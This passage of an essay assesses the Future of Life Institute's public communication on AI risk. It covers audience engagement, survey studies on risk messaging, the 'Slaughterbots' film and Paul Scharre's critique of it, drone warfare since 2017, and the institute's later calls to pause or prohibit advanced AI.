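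This is good evidence against the idea that a reader can only worry a fixed amount, but it doesn't answer Maynard, who was talking about money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It finds the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate problems largely unsupported, because attention to those problems held steady or grew as discussion of existential risk increased. Even so, attention to both could grow while one took money that the other needed more.

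### Telling the public

The technologists Maynard had described kept quiet because they feared public restrictions, and they were convinced they could fix the problems themselves. Conn doubted that openness would stop their research and asked Maynard whether that danger was real.

He thought there was some danger, but not much. Most people who hear about a new technology say "that's interesting" and get on with their lives. He considered genetically modified organisms, the example everyone brings up, a very unusual case. If people do object, it is better to find out early, because they will eventually learn what is happening and will be angrier if someone has hidden it from them. He added that researchers who talk to the public must sometimes take advice and change direction.

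Maynard relied on experience and gave no figures, and a technologist might reply that one case like genetically modified crops is enough to ruin a field. His argument about concealment is stronger, since it holds even if the public is hostile. But his reassurance was only partly good news for Conn. If most people are indifferent, researchers have little to fear from openness, but FLI would find it hard to get the public to take part.

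Earlier in the episode, Stilgoe had called for democratic control over the direction of technology, which he thought innovators should not decide alone. When Conn asked what that would mean for driverless cars, he said that governments should take charge and that companies should share control with the people responsible for public transport and safety. Conn did not say how much control she thought the public should have.

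### The audience that shouted back

Conn said in June 2018 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted "more voices in this conversation, and not just AI researchers". Her guest on the FLI podcast, Charlie Oliver, ran Tech 2025, which brought researchers together with audiences that included students, business people and pensioners. Oliver said she had held an event the previous December on using AI against opioid addiction. The speaker had helped create IBM's Watson question-answering system, and the audience included doctors, emergency workers and staff from treatment centres.

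The more the speaker talked about how algorithms could make decisions, the angrier the audience became. People stood up and shouted that addiction was emotional and that no algorithm was going to decide for them. He didn't notice and kept going, believing they would come to share his excitement, until Oliver had to take him off the stage. She concluded that researchers needed such meetings, though they would often be uncomfortable.

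This is Oliver's account, and she had a programme to promote. If it is accurate, a more balanced list of benefits and risks would not have won the audience over, because they knew more about addiction than the speaker did and objected to handing over decisions. In a more successful session she described, two young men who built chatbots for companies spent an evening designing one with a group that included a man of 75. They realised that the conversations they had been writing would never appeal to someone like him, and went back to redo much of their work.

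Oliver had also asked an audience to criticise FLI's own Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of a conference of researchers and business people. The discussion was heated. People wanted to know whose morals the principles represented and who would enforce them. Conn found this "a little bit unfortunate" and thought the audience had misinterpreted the document, which was meant partly to acknowledge that no single group should dictate morals.

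Perhaps they had, but they were asking much the same question as Elkus, and again she defended the experts' intentions without saying who should decide. Aguirre conceded later that year that few people from government or policy had taken part in the conversation behind the principles. The institute wanted more voices, so the audience's reaction was useful whether or not they had read the document correctly.

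In December Conn told Clark that she was speaking from "something of a bubble", surrounded by people who already knew about existential risk. She said that bringing in more diverse voices sounded nice in theory but was "incredibly hard" in practice. She was then helping the entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey prepare a summit at which participants would imagine a world about 20 years ahead, with advanced AI throughout. Dempsey planned to invite leaders from government, universities and industry. That would bring in more professions, but few of the people who had shouted at Oliver's speaker.

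### Two later tests of the message

Two recent studies give some idea of how the public responds to messages about AI risk, though neither used anything by Conn. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days that October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

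Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The abstract's claim that this was true "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, since existential risk came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge they have not tested these explanations on AI.

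The method forces people to choose, so it shows which messages are stronger but not whether the weakest has any effect. Picking a message in a survey is also easier than signing a petition. People in the focus groups cared about jobs, the winning theme, but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. Since all six themes were dangers, the test cannot show how a hopeful message would have done. If the problem with extinction is that it seems remote, settling other galaxies probably has the same problem. The results give more support to Conn's approach in 2015, when much of "The AI Wars" was about unemployment.

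The Seismic Foundation, which led the study, is a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks. This could work, and they have published their plan. But Maynard warns that people get angry when they later find out what someone chose not to tell them, and this warning applies to a campaigner who talks about jobs while mainly worrying about extinction.

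The other study found that a blunt argument about extinction can persuade people who come to hear it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers. Kestin and Soares asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

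The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the average rose by about 6 percentage points. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their starting estimates were already very high. The study had no control group, nobody checked whether the change lasted, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The audience also heard more than a blunt message. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 and raised objections, including the possibility that language models trained on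 human writing may be better able to understand human values.

The most interesting result for Conn's approach is that estimates rose even though the audience heard the objections. A warning can still work when it quotes critics such as Ng or LeCun. The study can't show that the objections helped, because no other audience heard the talk without them. It also can't show that hope is unnecessary, because nobody heard a hopeful version. The newcomers became more confident in their estimates after little more than an hour, which may mean that they understood the subject better or only that the speaker was persuasive.

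The two results are compatible, because people can decide that extinction is likely and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, advises supporters to avoid scaremongering and to offer hope, because otherwise they "just leave people feeling hopeless". Its *How to discuss AI Risks* offers a more modest hope than Conn's episode does, based on governments testing new models and citizens writing to their representatives. It offers no experimental evidence for its advice, but it gives worried readers something they can do now.

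## The film "Slaughterbots" and criticism of the institute's publicity

In November 2017 FLI funded "Slaughterbots", a film at least as frightening as the headlines FLI had complained about. It runs for just under eight minutes. The chief executive of a fictional arms company demonstrates on stage a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them. He promises buyers that nothing can stop it. Untraceable attacks follow on members of the US Congress and on students in several countries. Then Stuart Russell appears as himself and asks viewers to help prevent such weapons.

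Russell showed the film in Geneva during what Common Dreams (2017) called the first formal United Nations talks on limiting autonomous weapons. The film had more than 2 million views by late December. On its *Communications* page, the Future of Life Institute now claims over 75 million combined views for the film and its 2021 sequel.

Russell had the idea for the film. He told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that little of his one-page outline survived, and that the production company came up with the sales pitch and probably the title. Conn signed the later defence of the film, but Russell did not describe her as having any part in making it.

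Russell wanted a film because explanation had failed. A senior Defense Department official had assured him "with a straight face" that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, which was not what Russell had been warning about. The drones in the film feel nothing, much like the machines Conn had described to Chorost, and people are responsible for every death. Russell (2022) recalled that stills from the film gradually began to replace Terminators as illustrations in articles about autonomous weapons.

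### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked the film that December in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), but as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably". He thought the slick production kept viewers from noticing gaps in the logic. Propaganda is a fair label if it means a work made to win support for a policy, since Russell asks for that support on screen. Whether the film misleads people is a separate question, on which Scharre raised four objections that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes.

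The film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, and its other assumptions depend most on this one. An army might want a small drone to kill a sniper without wanting enough of them to empty a city.

The film also assumes that no defence works. Scharre called that a "farce", because the US government was already developing ways to jam, hack, catch or shoot down small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Where larger drones blast through a wall to let the small ones in, he proposed more layers of defence behind it. But the government may not have had a working defence yet, and chicken wire over a window would not protect a student walking across a campus.

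The film's third assumption is that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. Scharre distinguished these from crude weapons built from hobby drones, which he thought nobody could prevent. Mind Matters takes this as an admission that terrorists already have slaughterbot technology. That stretches his point, since he was talking about improvised weapons, not the polished ones in the film.

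Finally, terrorists must be able to launch large, coordinated attacks. Scharre, who ran CNAS's technology programme, returned to this in February 2018. Thirteen homemade drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and three remote-controlled boats had attacked a Saudi-flagged tanker. He expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but doubted that such groups would ever carry out one that amounted to mass destruction.

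He also doubted that a treaty would help, because it wouldn't stop terrorists from improvising and might not even cover the drones in the film, which are good at hitting only their intended targets. This was awkward for campaigners who had warned that autonomous weapons would hit civilians by accident. Russell came to think that this warning had been a strategic mistake.

### The reply that Conn signed

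Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied to Scharre in the same magazine on 23 January 2018, in "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Their central claim was that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", meaning that a few people could launch any number of them because none needs its own operator. They said that they and many other experts still found this plausible. They argued that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive, and they dismissed as "wishful thinking" the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer. Scharre called their reply thorough and thanked them for going through his article point by point.

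"Plausible" is a much more modest word than anything in the film, and I think the claim about scale is right. The appeal to history is weaker. Scharre later told Conn that there were enough successful and failed bans for both sides to pick the examples they liked. He counted landmines, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons among the successes, and submarine warfare and air-delivered weapons among the failures. He also told her that he was "a huge supporter" of the UN process and that weapons with no human control over targeting were unlikely to make war better. If the four meant that he wanted an unregulated arms race, they were unfair to him, and Conn had criticised Elkus for doing much the same to Russell.

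Before Scharre's article appeared, Russell had made a fuller case for a treaty in his interview with Crowder. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, he said, yet nobody mass-produces them, because the treaty keeps large quantities off the market and makes companies check who is buying the ingredients. He thought the same approach could work for drones. He accepted that autonomous weapons would become easier for small groups to make over time, but saw little reason for them to bother. Someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, he argued, since autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands.

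Russell and Scharre agreed that the technology was within reach and that no treaty would stop a small group with homemade drones. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether governments would build these drones by the million. If they would, a treaty against doing so could prevent the worst attacks, provided that the states most interested in the weapons signed and obeyed it; otherwise it would achieve little. In his February answer for CNAS, Scharre wrote that such disagreements had as much to do with politics, sociology and the behaviour of institutions as with engineering. AI researchers have no special authority on politics, sociology or institutions. Scharre had more experience of these subjects, but his view of what states would do was also a forecast.

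Conn handled the disagreement well afterwards. She gave Scharre the first and, it seems, one of the longest interviews in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), praised the nuance of his thinking, and told him that she personally supported a ban. In her introduction she said, "No one thinks the Terminator is in our future." Scharre questioned the whole campaign. He said that public pressure had worked against landmines because they were maiming people every day, whereas autonomous weapons were still hypothetical and "sound like science fiction". He thought that most past attempts to ban weapons had come from great powers worried about their own security, and that telling major governments they were about to break humanitarian law would not persuade them. Russell partly agreed, and had gone to Geneva in 2015 hoping to appeal to national self-interest.

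### Whether the film was sensational

A presentation is sensational if it wins attention by making a danger seem more certain, more imminent or more lurid than the evidence supports. A film can therefore depict a weapon accurately and still be sensational if it misleads people about how likely anyone is to use the weapon as shown. Even a film that is accurate on both points can leave viewers unsure whether they are watching the news.

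The film's technology is largely plausible. Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce something like the drone in under two years, without any research breakthroughs. Scharre agreed that the components existed. Lawfare published an outside assessment that such weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce and that defences against them were limited. However, the drone in the executive's hand is computer-generated, and nobody in 2017 could make drones coordinate as they do in the film.

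The film is weakest on likelihood. In the story all four of Scharre's assumptions come true, and no attack goes wrong. If each assumption had an even chance, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. Those numbers are only an illustration, and the assumptions are not independent, since mass production would make theft and large attacks easier. A 6 per cent chance of massacres would also be an excellent reason to make a film, but viewers don't learn whether the events shown are likely or only remotely possible. The executive says that nothing can stop his product, and viewers can't tell which of his claims the film-makers believe. When Crowder asked whether this was salesmanship, Russell replied, "of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" He then added that he himself knew of no effective countermeasures.

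The film also needed a caption at the beginning saying that it was fiction. Russell calls it a "short film" in his closing appeal, but that doesn't help anyone who stops watching early. The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons makes the Terminator look like a Disney film* labelled it clearly, yet Russell recalled that many of his AI colleagues had thought the sales presentation was real. He took this as a sign of how far the technology had come, but it is also a sign that the film itself should have been labelled more clearly. Russell adds to the problem by saying at the end that the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows the results of combining technologies that already exist, which is true of the drone but not of the massacres.

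FLI's best defence is that a sober approach had already been tried. Thousands of researchers had signed a letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, but officials were still talking about Skynet. At the Geneva meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction and said that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. People also don't object when a fire-safety film shows a house burning down, even though most houses never do. A critic could answer that people already know roughly how often houses burn, whereas most viewers of "Slaughterbots" had no similar way to judge how likely its events were.

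I find the critic more convincing. The film gives a better idea of autonomous weapons than a picture of a Terminator does, but Conn's explainer was clearer about the likelihood of any of the dangers it covered than the film is about how likely its scenario is. FLI could have kept the drama and added a caption and a sentence about what would have to go wrong before the scenario could happen.

The institute's later use of the word "Slaughterbots" is harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* now uses it as a name for autonomous weapons in general and states that the technology "is already here". The institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021), published after Conn's tenure, urged readers to demand that their countries "choose humanity, not Slaughterbots". A reader who has seen the film will naturally think that its swarms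 exist, but only much simpler weapons do.

### What drones have done since

A critic in the forum discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* said that three years had passed since the film and nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. By then Turkey had the Kargu-2, a drone about the size of a dinner plate. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) describes its use in Libya in March 2020 as the first known case of killer robots being sent to hunt people. According to the UN report, the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Russell says the report also described retreating fighters as having been "hunted down and remotely engaged". Neither statement establishes that a drone chose and killed a person without human help.

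The war in Ukraine has shown that governments will make small lethal drones in enormous numbers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports Vladimir Putin's statement in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. Scharre's doubts about mass production now look weaker, although he was discussing weapons for massacres and these drones are made for the battlefield. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not work together. He thought cooperative swarms would probably come over the next several decades.

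Defending against drones has proved harder than "chicken wire" suggests, but the idea of a mesh barrier has held up better than it might have. The American Conservative quotes Pavlo Tsybenko, a Ukrainian drone specialist, who said in 2023 that drones were "almost impossible to shoot down" and that only a net could help. He predicted nets over European cities, or at least over government buildings.

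Armed groups have also launched sizeable attacks. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's oil and gas output. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed responsibility. The drones probably didn't choose their own targets, and those used against the Russian base in Syria followed GPS routes set in advance, according to War on the Rocks. None of these attacks matches the film's central event, in which an autonomous swarm picks out civilians and kills them. The absence of such an event so far doesn't show the warning was wrong, but people who heard in 2017 that the technology already existed might reasonably have expected something closer to the film by now.

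### From safety research to prohibition

Conn had left FLI more than three years before it published its "pause letter" in March 2023. The signatories, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humans.

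Timnit Gebru and three co-authors, whose research on language models the letter had cited, objected within days. They said talk of powerful digital minds was hype that hid what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems and be accountable for the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that the letter focused on a speculative version of each danger. They worried more about people relying on inaccurate tools than about floods of deliberate disinformation, and more about security flaws in existing products than about machines escaping control.

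FLI replied that it was concerned about present harms too, and Tegmark said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter partly supports them, since it asked for independent audits, legal liability for harm and ways to identify AI-generated material. Gebru and her colleagues could have accepted much of that list. But most readers remember a letter by its main demand, and a six-month pause would have done little for a worker or an artist whom existing systems had already harmed. The complaint about hype is weaker, because AI has become far more capable since 2023 and a warning about systems that outperform people no longer sounds like an advertisement for the companies that make them.

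The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute lists Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon among the first signatories, and calls the coalition "stunningly broad". That breadth is politically impressive, but it isn't evidence about the danger, because signatories such as Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry are not authorities on it.

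Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. Russell defended the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. His reading is reasonable, because the text includes conditions for ending the prohibition. But FLI's own headline described it as a "Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence", so people could understandably take it for a ban. The statement doesn't answer Ball's question well enough, though engineers do judge some dangerous designs before building them, and it is reason to wait if a developer can't explain why a system would be safe.

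During Conn's years at FLI, the institute's introduction to AI described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and said that the best way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". The pause letter and the statement, by contrast, are both attempts to impede that growth. Anthony Aguirre, now the institute's executive director, has since written an essay on why and how to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and FLI has run a national US advertising campaign for regulation.

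The change is easier to justify than it looks. When most researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI was decades away, it made sense to spend the time on safety research. Someone who still sees a race between AI and the work of making it safe, but now expects much less time, may decide that AI development has to slow down to achieve the same aim. But researchers who supported FLI because it didn't want to hold AI back would now be supporting an organisation that wants to.

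FLI has also offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible visions of a good future with advanced AI, and on its communications page it promises to emphasise positive steps and use evidence-based methods. The same page features a video from May 2026 called "Why the job market is collapsing". Whatever the video argues, its title would have fitted the coverage FLI disliked in 2015. The old introduction now mentions slaughterbots but still includes the sentence about not impeding AI.
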